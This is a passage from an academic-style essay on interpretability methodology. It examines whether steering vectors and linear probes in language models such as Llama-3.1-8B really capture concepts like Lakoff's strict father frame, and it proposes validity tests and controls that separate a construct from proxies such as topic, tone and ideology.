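The tiny network with the idle third coordinate has

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Take $v = (1, 0, 0)$ and $n = (0, 0, 5)$. Both $v$ and $v + n = (1, 0, 5)$ change the output by $(1, 0)$, but the cosine between them is only

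$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1}\,\sqrt{26}} \approx 0.2.$$

The vector $(1, 0, -5)$ also has the same effect, although it points in nearly the opposite direction to $(1, 0, 5)$ (their cosine is −0.92). Nobody could tell from the output which of the three vectors was the network's own representation.

This matters a good deal for research that compares the angles between directions, such as the tests of Schwartz's circle of values. Abootorabi and colleagues found that some methods steered a model well with directions whose arrangement hardly resembled the circle. This is roughly what we would expect if many different directions could produce the same behaviour.

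The proof is less general than its conclusion suggests. In Llama-3.1-8B, $J$ has about 128,000 rows, one for each token in the list, and 4,096 columns. A matrix with more rows than columns need not have any nonzero $n$ with $Jn = 0$. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on research suggesting that in very large networks the output effectively depends on fewer directions than there are coordinates. $J$ also changes with the prompt. Adding $n$ to a steering vector may make no difference to a story about a curfew but may well change the answer to a question about taxes, and the two steering vectors are equivalent only if adding $n$ makes no difference on any prompt. It seems more realistic to argue that many vectors behave similarly on the prompts a researcher happens to test.

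They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and a smaller Qwen model with five traits, such as formality and politeness. They computed a steering vector from 50 pairs of prompts, then made a second version by adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1. They ran both versions on 100 new prompts and used separate classifiers to rate the texts. With ten random vectors for each trait, the ratings differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference. In a larger test with 50 random vectors, the average difference exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of model and trait.

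Small differences are unsurprising in this test because the original vector was still there. If the original had a length of 5 and a perpendicular vector of length 1 were added, the sum would have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original. The experiment mainly shows that a steering vector still works after a little random noise is added.

A second experiment compared vectors extracted by two methods. The cosines between paired vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. The two sentiment vectors in Llama had the cosine of −0.54, so they pointed in largely opposite directions, yet their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This fits the theory, but it would also happen if neither vector had much effect, so each also needs to be compared with the unsteered model.

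In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Tübingen, Braun (2025) found a similar pattern in a more varied set of behaviours. Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt on 36 sets of questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. For the same behaviour, different kinds of prompt gave vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well.

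Researchers could reduce the ambiguity by preferring the shortest vector with a given effect, which in the tiny network is $(1, 0, 0)$. But if strict father texts move the activation by $(1, 0, 5)$, the longer vector correctly describes how the activations differ between texts, and the shorter one describes only the part of that difference that affects the output. Either could reasonably be called "the direction for the concept".

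### Favouring what the model already finds likely

A more specific worry is that a steering vector may work for a reason unrelated to the concept. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose such a reason for question answering. (They are not the Yu and colleagues who studied moral foundations.)

Suppose a model reads that a grandfather and his grandson were both at a shop, and that one of them had trouble with his phone. It then has to say which one. The scene does not tell, so the right answer is that nobody can know, but a model with a stereotype about old people might name the grandfather. It could do so in many ways, such as "The grandfather" or "It was the older man". Yu, Li and colleagues call the set of all continuations that give the same answer an answer basin. The mass of a basin is the total probability of those continuations. For question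 $q$ and answer $a$,

$$m_q(a) = \sum_{y\,:\,\text{answer}(y) = a} P(y \mid q).$$

If the ways of naming the grandfather have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, that basin has a mass of 0.6.

The hypothesis is that a linear direction tracks mass, and that probes for concepts such as correctness often pick up this direction. Let $\bar h_q(a)$ be the average activation at the end of answer $a$. Then some direction $w$ should satisfy

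$$\log\frac{m_q(a)}{m_q(b)} \cdot w^\top\big[\bar h_q(a) - \bar h_q(b)\big] > 0$$

for any two answers with different masses, so that the likelier answer always scores higher along $w$. Models tend to find right answers likelier than wrong ones. A probe for mass would therefore look like a probe for correctness on most questions.

To separate the two, the researchers trained correctness probes on two selections of questions. The model gave the right answer a much higher probability than the wrong one in the first selection, and a much lower probability in the second. In both, the right answer was labelled "correct". They then tested both kinds of probe on the same new questions, alongside a simple baseline that picks the answer whose words have the highest average probability under the model. They used four models and three tests, which covered school science, safety and social bias (BBQ,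 which has questions like the one about the phone). In all twelve combinations, the first kind of probe did better than the baseline and the second kind did worse.

Probes were also trained on pairs of wrong answers, with the more likely one as the positive example, so the training data contained no right answers. On the science questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B still picked the right answer 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the baseline. A probe can therefore pick right answers well without having learned anything about correctness.

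The effect of steering vectors also reversed. In a Gemma model with four billion parameters, the researchers took the average activation for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, and added this vector while the model processed new questions. On both the safety test and BBQ, the vector raised the probability of whichever answer the model already favoured more than that of the other answer, even when the favoured answer was wrong.

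A vector that only strengthens the model's existing preference could look like a correctness vector. Suppose, as an invented example, that each question has two possible answers and steering squares the odds between them. An answer with a probability of 60 percent has odds of 1.5, which steering raises to 2.25, or a probability of 69 percent. If the right answer starts at 60 percent on 70 questions and at 40 percent on another 30, its average probability rises from 54 to about 58 percent. A researcher who looked only at the average would think that the vector promotes right answers, even though it lowers their probability from 40 to 31 percent on the 30 questions where the model initially favored the wrong answer.

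On BBQ, that would mean a vector intended to reduce a model's bias could strengthen its stereotypes on the questions where it already had them.

The experiments don't rule out that models represent correctness or bias separately from probability. The researchers chose training pairs with the largest gaps in probability mass, which made mass easy for the probes to learn. A probe trained on right and wrong answers that were equally likely might find correctness. Activations for right and wrong answers did overlap more as the gap shrank, but the plots show only the directions in which activations vary most, and a smaller difference could exist along another direction.

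The scope is also limited to question answering, mostly with a fixed list of answers, and the steering reversal comes from one model. The hypothesis seems unable to explain the partisan steering by Kim and colleagues, who got conservative essays from a model that usually wrote liberal ones. A vector that only strengthened existing preferences would have made the essays more liberal. The objection applies more directly to the steering tests of Schwartz's values, in which models had to choose between two prepared answers.

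### Why steering works on some questions and not others

A steering vector that works on average can have no effect, or a harmful one, on many individual questions. Braun looked for the reasons in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using vectors computed by averaging the difference in activations between answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't. Two properties of the training data predicted how reliable a vector would be.

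The first was how closely the differences from individual examples agreed in direction. Braun found that behaviours were easier to steer when their examples agreed more closely. For example, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) have an average of (3, 0), which represents both well because its cosine with each is 0.95. The differences (3, 1) and (−2, 1) have an average of (0.5, 1), whose cosine is 0.71 with the first and 0 with the second. Adding this average would push the second example at right angles to its own difference.

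The second property was how well the vector separated answers that showed the behaviour from answers that didn't. Steering tended to be unreliable when the activations for the two overlapped along the vector. Braun takes both results to suggest that steering fails when one straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

Another possibility is that the training examples don't belong together. A collection of strict father texts might include an angry parent, a judge who gives a long sentence and a senator who wants lower taxes. If the model represents these differently, their average would be a poor steering vector for all of them, even if the model had a good direction for each. Low agreement among the examples is a useful warning in either case, and researchers can check for it before steering.

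### Which claims apply to new cases?

Joshi and colleagues argue that many disputes about interpretability arise because researchers have evidence for one kind of claim but make another. They use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that sorts claims into three levels, where evidence for a claim at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next. A claim about association might be that activations in layer 17 predict whether a text is a strict father text. A claim about intervention might be that changing those activations changes how often the model writes such texts. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, for instance that Mr. Johnson would have forgiven his daughter if one activation had been different while the model wrote that story.

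Most steering experiments provide evidence at the second level, but only for one way of changing the activations and one set of prompts. For example, a researcher might find that adding a certain vector in layer 16 raises the share of strict father stories from 10 to 60 percent when the prompt asks for a family scene. That would be little evidence of what the vector does to a speech on crime. To extend the finding to speeches, the researcher needs either new experiments or a reason to think that the model handles both kinds of text in the same way.

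Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to say which explanations their evidence leaves open. In the tiny network, experiments on the output cannot distinguish $(1, 0, 0)$ from $(1, 0, 5)$ or any other vector that begins with 1 and 0, and more data of the same kind would not help. Similarly, if the tone of the training texts changes whenever their topic does, researchers cannot tell from those texts alone whether a method has found tone or topic.

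### Controls for steering experiments

The objections call for different controls, and a study that uses one of them may still be open to the rest.

| Control | Objection it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Steer with random directions | Any disturbance might have the same effect | A direction for a related topic would also beat a random one |
| Give all vectors the same length | One vector may do more only because it is longer | The vector may still represent something else |
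| Measure side effects | The vector may change much more than the concept | Researchers find only the effects they look for |
| Test on new tasks | The vector may replay an instruction or strengthen existing preferences | Other vectors may do equally well |

Outperforming random directions is an easy test, because in Llama-3.1-8B they are nearly perpendicular to any steering vector. If only the part along the steering vector matters, a random vector whose cosine with it is 1/64 will have less than 2 percent of the steering vector's effect. Almost any direction that corresponds to something in the text would do better. A harder control uses vectors for other concepts, such as sadness or old age. Each vector should get the same number of attempts, since the *Science* study's procedure keeps whichever of several steering strengths works best. Wang and Veitch's comparison of chosen and random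 attention heads is a good model for this.

Yu, Li and colleagues found that training questions with larger gaps in mass produce longer vectors, which steer more strongly. Much of that advantage disappeared when they gave the vectors equal lengths, so without this control they could have concluded that some questions reveal the concept better than others. Equal lengths make vectors comparable only within a model, though. Davarmanesh and colleagues steered nearly every layer with directions of length 1, which they multiplied by at most 1 for Llama-3.1-8B but by 15 to 21 for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

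Side effects can reveal that a steering vector represents more than the concept it is named after. Beaglehole and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards the American football player Cam Newton and asked what Newton was known for. With a direction from their own method, the model described the football player's career. With a direction from linear regression, it credited Newton with the laws of motion and the invention of the first baseball in 1876. A judge who only checked whether the answer mentioned sport might have accepted both answers. The test suite *SteeringSafety* (2025) checks for such effects systematically, for example by measuring whether steering a model away from made-up answers also changes its tendency to flatter users or its moral judgements.

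*AXBENCH* (2025), another test suite, scores how well a method detects a concept separately from how well it steers, and includes ordinary prompting as a comparison. A one-line prompt can make a model write a strict father story, but its success isn't evidence of where the frame is in the network. Steering has to show something more, such as an effect that one direction has by itself across many kinds of text.

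New tasks are therefore probably the most informative control. For question answering, they should include questions that the model initially gets wrong, because a vector that only makes the model's initial answers more likely will fail on them. For a frame, they should include texts on subjects absent from the training examples. Some results already do fairly well by this standard. The direction from appliance reviews changed the opinion of homework that the model expressed, directions from politicians' names changed essays about marriage and immigration, and a direction from moral vignettes shifted several answers about values as Schwartz's theory predicts. Directions that work across such different texts probably have something to do with the concepts.

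None of these controls can show that a direction is the only one that would work. Researchers could get closer to the model's own representation by recording how the activations change when the unsteered model reads strict father texts, then adding different parts of that change separately to see which ones affect what it writes. In the tiny network, the texts might move the activation by $(1, 0, 5)$. Adding $(1, 0, 0)$ would change the output and adding $(0, 0, 5)$ would not, which would show that the network uses the change in the first component but not the change in the third.

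## How can one tell a construct from a proxy such as topic or tone?

Suppose a probe gives the story of Mr. Johnson a high "strict father" score and an article about sailing a low one. The probe may be responding to the frame, to fathers or to scolding. The experiments so far don't rule out several such alternatives. The Llama-3 comparison texts differed from the family stories in topic, and probes for ideology did well when given little more than a politician's name. Steering doesn't rule them out either, since a direction that makes a model write about angry fathers might represent anger rather than the frame.

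Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly either. They treat a questionnaire as a measuring instrument and collect several kinds of evidence that it measures the intended construct. A probe is also a measuring instrument because it turns activations into scores, so it needs similar evidence.

### What makes a measure valid

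The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the classic account in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They considered tests that have no accepted benchmark, so researchers have to rely on theory. A theory links a construct to other constructs and to observable things. Cronbach and Meehl called these links a nomological network, and a measure gains support when its scores match the network's predictions. Robert Adcock and David Collier's *Measurement Validity* (2001) proposed a shared standard for qualitative and quantitative research in political science.

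The table applies the main kinds of evidence to a strict father probe.

| Evidence | What it requires | Example for the strict father |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Small changes in procedure leave the scores much the same | Retraining on other stories ranks new texts in nearly the same order |
| Content validity | The examples cover what the theory includes | The training texts show rules, legitimate authority and self-reliance as well as punishment |
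| Convergent validity | The scores agree with an independent measure of the same construct | Readers who don't know how the texts were made rate the same ones as strict |
| Discriminant validity | The scores differ from those of things the theory keeps apart | Topic, anger and length don't account for the scores |
| Fit with the network | The scores relate to other things as the theory predicts | A probe trained on family stories also separates arguments about welfare |

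Reliability is the easiest of these to show, but it can't replace the others. A program that counts the word *father* is perfectly reliable because it gives each text the same score every time, but it measures only how often the word appears.

### Giving a distance the name of a concept

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Proxy Presumption* that computational social science often skips this work. Researchers turn each text into an embedding, here a single list of numbers. They then compute something convenient, such as the cosine between two embeddings, and call the result novelty, creativity or bias.

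Their main argument starts from a simple model in which every text depends on the construct $c$ and on nuisances $z$, meaning anything else that shapes it. Take a single nuisance, and let $c$ be how strict a text is and $z$ how much it is about families. Suppose the two are independent and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Now define two mixtures:

$$c' = 0.6c + 0.8z, \qquad z' = -0.8c + 0.6z.$$

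$c'$ and $z'$ also follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 (0.36 + 0.64 = 1), and they are independent because their covariance is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Describing the texts with $c'$ and $z'$ therefore fits exactly as well as using $c$ and $z$, so we cannot tell from unlabelled text, however much we have, which of these variables is strictness.

Even an embedding that kept the two apart could mislead. If its first part holds the construct and its second part the nuisance, the cosine between texts $i$ and $j$ is

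$$\frac{c_i \cdot c_j + z_i \cdot z_j}{\sqrt{\|c_i\|^2+\|z_i\|^2}\,\sqrt{\|c_j\|^2+\|z_j\|^2}}.$$

Suppose each editorial's vector is the sum of a construct part of length 1 and a topic part of length 3, at right angles to each other. A strict and a nurturing editorial on the same topic, with opposite construct parts, have a cosine of (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.8. Two strict editorials on unrelated topics have a cosine of (1 + 0)/10 = 0.1. Anyone who used the cosine to measure shared framing would wrongly conclude that the first pair shares a framing and the second does not.

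The proof depends on the bell curves and covers only methods that use no labels. Probes use labels, which add the information that the texts alone lack. But the labels help only if the construct and the nuisance vary separately. If every strict text is about a family and no other text is, then $c$, $z$ and any positively weighted mixture of the two can fit the labels equally well.

Li and colleagues propose a set of tests, and the one they rely on most has two steps. Researchers first try to predict the scores from the nuisances:

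$$\hat{C}_i = \alpha + \sum_k \gamma_k Z_{k,i} + \epsilon_i,$$

where $\hat C_i$ is the score of text $i$ and each $Z_k$ is a nuisance such as length or topic. Then they check whether the scores help to predict human labels once the nuisances are already in the equation.

One test examined a gratitude score on about 54,000 short comments that people had labelled with emotions. Length and style explained 2 percent of the variation in the score, while topic explained 78 percent. Topic and style alone ranked a grateful comment above a comment not labelled as grateful 96.6 percent of the time, and adding the score raised this to 98.3 percent.

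The 78 percent is less damning than it sounds, because "topic" in this test is a summary of which words a comment contains. The highest-scoring comments include "Thanks!!" and "Thank you!", and thanking is how people express gratitude, so removing everything that word use can predict would remove much of the construct too. The test does point to a weakness, since one of the false positives is an insult that begins with "thank you". But whether a word is a nuisance or a legitimate sign of the construct depends on the theory. Lakoff's strict father punishes, so *punish* is a fair indicator of the frame, as long as the probe detects more than that word.

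Li and colleagues also examined 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that propose computational measures of social constructs. Eleven gave solid evidence of reliability. Only one showed convergent validity against an independent measure. None fully ruled out that its scores reflected something other than the construct, although eleven made some attempt. The sample is small, the ratings are coarse, and Li and colleagues don't report how far independent raters would agree on them. Still, the gap between reliability and discriminant validity is large enough that changing a few ratings wouldn't remove it.

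Li and colleagues suggest a remedy that suits frames well, which is to score each text before and after a language model rewrites it to remove the construct but keep the topic, then take the difference. For an editorial on prisons, the subtraction would cancel the part of the probe's score that comes from the topic. They did not include this method in their gratitude test. Its obvious weakness is that the result depends on what the rewriting model treats as the strict father frame, and the rewrite may remove the editorial's anger as well.

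### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Researchers often defend a measure by showing that it agrees with human coders, who read texts and assign them to categories. Pita (2026) argues in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* that such agreement establishes reliability but not validity. The paper is about language models as coders, but the argument applies equally to probes that researchers check against human labels.

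Pita calls a coder "theory-naive" if it assigns codes without testing the relations that define the construct. In the paper's thought experiment, a boy and a robot find an inscription in a cave about people who died there. The robot notices the vocabulary of death and concludes that the inscription is a warning. The boy has learned that a warning turns readers away from the dead while a consecration keeps them close, and he sees that the inscription is a request to follow. Both kinds of inscription use the same words. If most inscriptions are warnings, the robot could agree with the boy about most of them without checking what separates a warning from a consecration.

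The clearest example of a model relying on a proxy is an experiment by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, who trained models to judge whether one sentence implies another. A model can often answer correctly by saying yes whenever the sentences share most of their words. McCoy and colleagues wrote test cases where this shortcut fails, such as "the father praised the teacher" and "the teacher praised the father". Accuracy on these cases fell below 10 percent, while guessing would give 50. The models were older and the task was simple, but the experiment shows that a shortcut can stay hidden until someone writes examples that separate it from the construct.

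Another case is authority, the moral foundation closest to the strict father. A language model found authority in a set of texts 96 percent more often than human coders did. After researchers added worked examples to the prompt, it found authority in the same texts 38 percent less often than the coders did. Because a change to the prompt turned overcounting into undercounting, the model's labels can't be a very direct measure of the construct.

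Pita also cites a study of 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their hosts in Bangladesh. The models' errors depended on who was speaking, enough to reverse an apparent relationship in the data. That is a serious warning for anyone who uses such codes, but the best model agreed only modestly with the human coders (an F1 of 0.41). The study shows a pattern in the wrong codes, so it doesn't explain how the models produced the correct ones.

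Pita's remedy, "grain calibration", splits a construct into yes-or-no questions. For the care foundation, the questions are whether a text refers to suffering or vulnerability, whether the welfare of a sentient being is at stake, and whether the writer takes a stance on it. A language model answers each question and quotes the passage that supports its answer. A simple formula fitted to human codes then combines the answers:

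$$P(\text{care}) = \sigma(b_0 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + b_3 x_3).$$

If the first question has nearly all the weight, the codes depend on words about suffering, and the researcher has to revise the questions.

Pita has not yet reported a test of the method on data. The weights may also be harder to interpret than the proposal suggests. In ordinary texts, writers who describe suffering usually deplore it, so the answers to the first and third questions will mostly coincide, and the data will hardly determine how to divide the weight between them. Pita treats such overlap as a sign that the researcher has split the construct badly, but it could reflect how people write. The fitted weights also depend on the human codes, so if the coders relied on the vocabulary, the formula will reproduce that habit.

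Splitting a construct into parts helps researchers test probes. A researcher could label strict father texts separately for rules, punishment, legitimate authority and the belief that hardship builds character. If a probe's scores rose with punishment but stayed flat when the other parts were added, the probe would be detecting punishment rather than the whole construct.

### How well do people agree about frames?

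All of these checks rely at some point on human judgement, and people disagree about frames. The best-known collection of labelled examples comes from *The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015), for which 19 undergraduates labelled thousands of American newspaper articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. The students marked the passages that used any of 15 broad frames, such as "economic" or "morality", and chose a primary frame for each article.

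Card and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. For the marked passages, it ranged from 0.08 for same-sex marriage to 0.23 for smoking. These low values overstate the disagreement, because alpha also falls when coders choose the same frame but begin or end the passage in different places. Some disagreements, however, were about the frame itself. In a 2006 editorial on immigration, one student labelled a paragraph about critics' demands "policy prescription" and another labelled it "public opinion".

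Agreement on the primary frame was higher. *Decoding News Narratives* (Pastorino, Sivakumar and Moosavi, 2024) reports a figure of 0.60. In a supplement, Card and colleagues report 0.78 for a procedure in which pairs of students discussed the articles they disagreed about. That figure somewhat overstates the coders' agreement, because a second pair reconsidered only the disputed articles and could see the first pair's choices, while all the undisputed articles counted as agreements.

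Kunjar and colleagues worked with seven narrower frames in news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two of the researchers, who had written the definitions themselves, each coded 100 articles. They used Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The researchers agreed on 86 percent of their first decisions, but kappa was only 0.57. Most frames are absent from most articles, so two people who usually answer "no" will agree about two-thirds of the time by chance. After the researchers discussed their differences and coded again, kappa rose to 0.84. Against the final labels, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.63, and two smaller models that anyone can download reached between 0.46 and 0.52.

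The improvement from 0.57 to 0.84 shows that two people can learn to apply a frame the same way. A third person with the same definitions might still apply it differently, because the discussion may have settled questions that the definitions leave open. The frame about international relations, which covers both calls for cooperation and calls to put the nation first, started at 0.39 and reached only 0.71.

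People without that shared practice vary much more. Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, gave ten annotators ten immigration articles from the Media Frames Corpus. The annotators chose between three and six different primary frames for each article. On each article, between zero and seven annotators chose the corpus label, and 32 of the 100 choices matched it. The researchers picked five of the articles because a language model had disagreed with the corpus on them, so the sample was probably harder than average.

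Critics of the Media Frames Corpus object that categories such as "economic" and "health and safety" are topics rather than frames. On that view, a probe trained on these labels would detect topics even if it worked perfectly. Alonso del Barrio and colleagues reply that the same category can be a topic or a frame. Fairness is only the topic of a headline about migrants demanding equal pay, but it serves as an explanation in one that blames unequal treatment for tension at work. The labels don't record whether a coder saw a topic or a frame.

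Tone can also be mistaken for a construct. Pastorino and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether headlines were framed, and found that it tended to mistake emotional language for framing. A headline can be emotional without selecting one side of an issue, or select one side in calm language. A probe trained on such a model's labels would learn to detect emotion instead of framing.

Disagreement between coders also limits what a probe's accuracy can show. Suppose every text has one of two frames, and two coders each identify the true one 85 percent of the time, with independent errors. They will agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5 percent, of texts. A probe that always found the true frame would match each coder on only 85 percent. A probe that matched one coder on 95 percent would have learned that coder's habits, or whatever features of the text produced them.

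Card and colleagues would question whether there is a true frame. They regard many of the disagreements as valid differences in interpretation and keep them in the data. A probe could be trained to reflect this by predicting what share of readers see the frame. Asking a language model to write strict father stories avoids visible disagreement, because the label comes from the request. But it doesn't settle what the frame is, and the probe is then trained on the model's version of a strict father.

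### Do people think in Lakoff's two family models?

A probe for the strict father faces a further problem, because researchers disagree about whether Lakoff's models describe people well. The most favourable evidence comes from *Measuring moral politics* (2020), in which Matthew Feinberg and colleagues found that answers to a questionnaire about strict and nurturing parenting predicted opinions on abortion, taxes and same-sex marriage. The pattern held in several countries and in a representative American sample. People in the political middle tended to endorse both family models. Messages with strict father framing moved these people towards conservative positions, and nurturing framing moved them the other way. That experiment comes closest to supporting Lakoff's claim that the family models partly shape political thinking.

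Other surveys support the strict half of the theory better than the nurturing half. Janoff-Bulman, Carnes and Sheikh (2014), in *Parenting and Politics*, asked American students how their parents had raised them. Restrictive parenting predicted conservative views, but nurturing parenting did not predict liberal ones. This test is indirect, since Lakoff's theory concerns people's picture of the ideal family, which may differ from the one they grew up in.

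Miles and Vaisey (2015), in *Morality and politics*, compared Lakoff's theory with three rivals in a national survey of 1,508 American adults. On a measure of how closely the answers within each scale correlated, with a maximum of 1, the strict father scale scored 0.78 and the nurturing parent scale 0.48. The survey used shortened scales, and some from better-established theories scored no better, so the low figure may reflect the questionnaire more than nurturance itself.

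All 19 moral scales together explained a third of the variation in political orientation. When Miles and Vaisey entered them all at once, a difference of one standard deviation on the strict father scale went with a difference of only 0.08 standard deviations in conservatism, and the nurturing parent scale had no clear effect of its own. Strict father beliefs may still be related to politics, because they overlap with the scales for respect for authority, tradition and religious rules, and a general factor for "order" that combined these scales was the strongest predictor (0.37).

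The strict father construct has trouble with discriminant validity even among people. A direction in a network that fits strict father texts may be a direction for order in general, and the surveys give little reason to expect anything narrower. Among the strict father questions, the one that best predicted conservatism was about discipline as a way to build character, while the questions about obedience and talking back did not improve the prediction. This one result favours Lakoff, whose strict father also punishes to build self-discipline.

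The two family scales correlated at 0.20, so people who scored high on one were slightly more likely to score high on the other. But a probe trained to tell strict texts from nurturing ones treats the two frames as opposite ends of one line. A safer design would have readers rate each text separately for both frames, and would include texts that use both or neither.

### A test that separates the frame from its proxies

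To tell a construct from a proxy, researchers can collect texts in which the two vary independently. For the strict father frame, this means writing both strict and nurturing texts about the same topics: family life, public budgets and crime. In Lakoff's theory, the frame carries over from the family to the nation, so a probe that learned the frame from family stories alone should also be able to sort policy arguments, while a probe that learned only to detect stern parents would not be able to sort arguments about a budget.

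Topic is only the first thing to control. In policy texts, a strict frame usually comes with a conservative position, so a probe for ideology could pass the test as well. Writers therefore need to produce arguments in which frame and position don't match:

| Text | Strict father reasoning | Nurturing parent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Family story about a lie | A father takes away his daughter's phone, because children learn self-discipline from penalties | A father talks it over with his daughter, because children learn self-discipline from being understood |
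| For cutting public spending | People who must fend for themselves learn self-discipline | Families who keep more of their pay can look after each other |
| Against cutting public spending | Without tax inspectors, rich people who break the rules escape their penalties | People who feel secure learn to look after themselves and others |
| For longer prison sentences | Offenders learn to obey from penalties | Victims need time to recover in safety |
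| Against longer prison sentences | Idle years in a cell teach nobody self-discipline, but hard work does | Offenders who receive care learn to care for others |

Both family stories mention self-discipline, which both of Lakoff's models value. The texts should also match in length and, as far as possible, in vocabulary, so that they differ in how the words are related. Tone should be balanced too, with half of the strict texts calm and half angry, and the same split among the nurturing texts.

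That makes 20 combinations: four for the family stories (two frames and two tones) and eight for each policy topic (two frames, two positions and two tones). With 50 texts for each, a researcher would need 1,000. Several people and several language models should write them, each contributing to every combination, so that no frame is tied to one writer's style. Readers who don't know the intended frame should then rate the texts, and the researcher should report how far they agree.

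After training the probe on the 200 family stories, the researcher records its average score for each kind of policy text. Imagine these invented results:

| | Conservative position | Liberal position |
|---|---|---|
| Strict frame | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Nurturing frame | 0.8 | −1.2 |

The average difference is 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4 between the two frames and 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2.0 between the two positions, so this probe mainly detects conservatism. A researcher who tested only the usual combinations, strict with conservative and nurturing with liberal, would have seen a gap of 1.2 − (−1.2) = 2.4 and mistaken the probe for an excellent frame detector.

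The comparison should rest on how the probe ranks texts about the same topic, because a probe fitted to stories may put all policy texts on one side of its zero point. This seems to have happened when Tam applied a probe trained on tweets to unfinished sentences. The researcher should also train a simple classifier on word counts from the same family stories. If the classifier does as well as the probe on the policy texts, word counts are enough to explain the result without the activations.

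### Control tasks

A good score could also come from the probe itself. With 4,096 weights and 200 training stories, a probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Testing on new stories only partly guards against this. If the new stories share characters, settings or writers with the training stories, the probe can score well by using associations it learned between those features and the labels.

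John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this ability. They worked on grammar, where a probe might predict whether each word is a noun or a verb. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary receives an arbitrary label by lot and keeps it wherever it appears. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which one. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

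$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

For frames, a researcher could invent 40 families, write several stories about each, and assign each family a label by coin toss. The same kind of probe would then be trained to predict these labels and tested on new stories about the same families. Suppose the original probe distinguishes strict from nurturing frames with 90 percent accuracy. If the probe trained on coin-toss labels reaches 88 percent, this kind of probe can score well by memorizing families, and the 90 percent is weak evidence that the original probe found the frame. If it reaches 55 percent, memorization explains much less of the original result. Shuffling the labels of individual texts, as Kim and colleagues did with politicians' scores, is a simpler control, but memorizing one text's shuffled label doesn't help the probe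 predict another's.

Control tasks don't show whether a probe is detecting topic or tone instead of the construct. A probe that detects anger would still have high selectivity, because anger is present in the texts and labels assigned to families by coin toss don't track it. Ruling out such proxies requires the crossed texts, while control tasks check for a different problem.

### What the results would mean

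| Result on the policy texts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The probe sorts new family stories well but policy texts at chance | It detects strict parents, not a frame that extends to politics |
| It follows the position when frame and position conflict | It detects ideology |
| It ranks angry texts above calm ones, whatever their frame | It detects tone |
| It follows the frame across topics, positions and tones, and does better than word counts | It detects something close to Lakoff's frame, or a general concern with order |
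| A probe trained on policy texts works on them, but the family probe doesn't | The model distinguishes the frames in each area without a shared direction |
| It fails on new family stories too | The layer, the labels or the assumption of a straight direction may be wrong |

Real results will probably reflect a mixture of construct and proxy. With 400 texts on each policy topic, chance would typically move an accuracy of 50 percent by about 2.5 points, so a transfer accuracy of 57 or 58 percent would be statistically significant. The transfer would still be weak, and a researcher who reported only its significance would give the wrong impression.

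The fourth result leaves two explanations because a preference for order appears in both family life and politics. The researcher could separate them by adding texts that value order but contain no authority that punishes or teaches, such as praise for a well-kept archive or a punctual railway. High scores for these texts would favour the broader explanation.

None of the results would show whether Lakoff is right about people. A model may fail to link fathers with budgets even though voters do, or it may link them because its training data include Lakoff's books and articles about them. One could partly test the second possibility by trying the probe on arguments about subjects those writings are unlikely to cover, such as rules for electric scooters or fines for late library books, to see whether it still works when the model can't draw on a ready-made list of strict father opinions.

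## Should what is inside a model be described in human concepts?

If researchers found a direction in Llama-3-8B that separated strict father texts from nurturing ones regardless of topic, tone or political position, they would still have to decide what to call it. "Strict father" is Lakoff's name for a pattern in how Americans think about politics, but a network trained to predict text may contain something that only partly resembles that pattern.

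*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the word "feature" both for a pattern inside the model and for what the pattern represents. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. Two researchers can agree that a direction exists in the model and that steering along it works, yet disagree about its content.

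### When does an activation represent something?

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed that an activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the activation can misrepresent the property. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) restates these three conditions.

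Information has a standard measure. If $Z$ is the label of a text and $h$ the activation, then

$$I(h;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. With two equally common labels, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. Coordinate 133, the one that Asghari and Nenno found for the strict father, scored 0.81 on held-out texts. If that means it sorted 81 percent of them correctly, with errors equally common in both groups, about 0.7 bits of uncertainty remain and the coordinate supplies 0.3. This condition is easy to meet, and the 0.3 bits may be about fathers in general.

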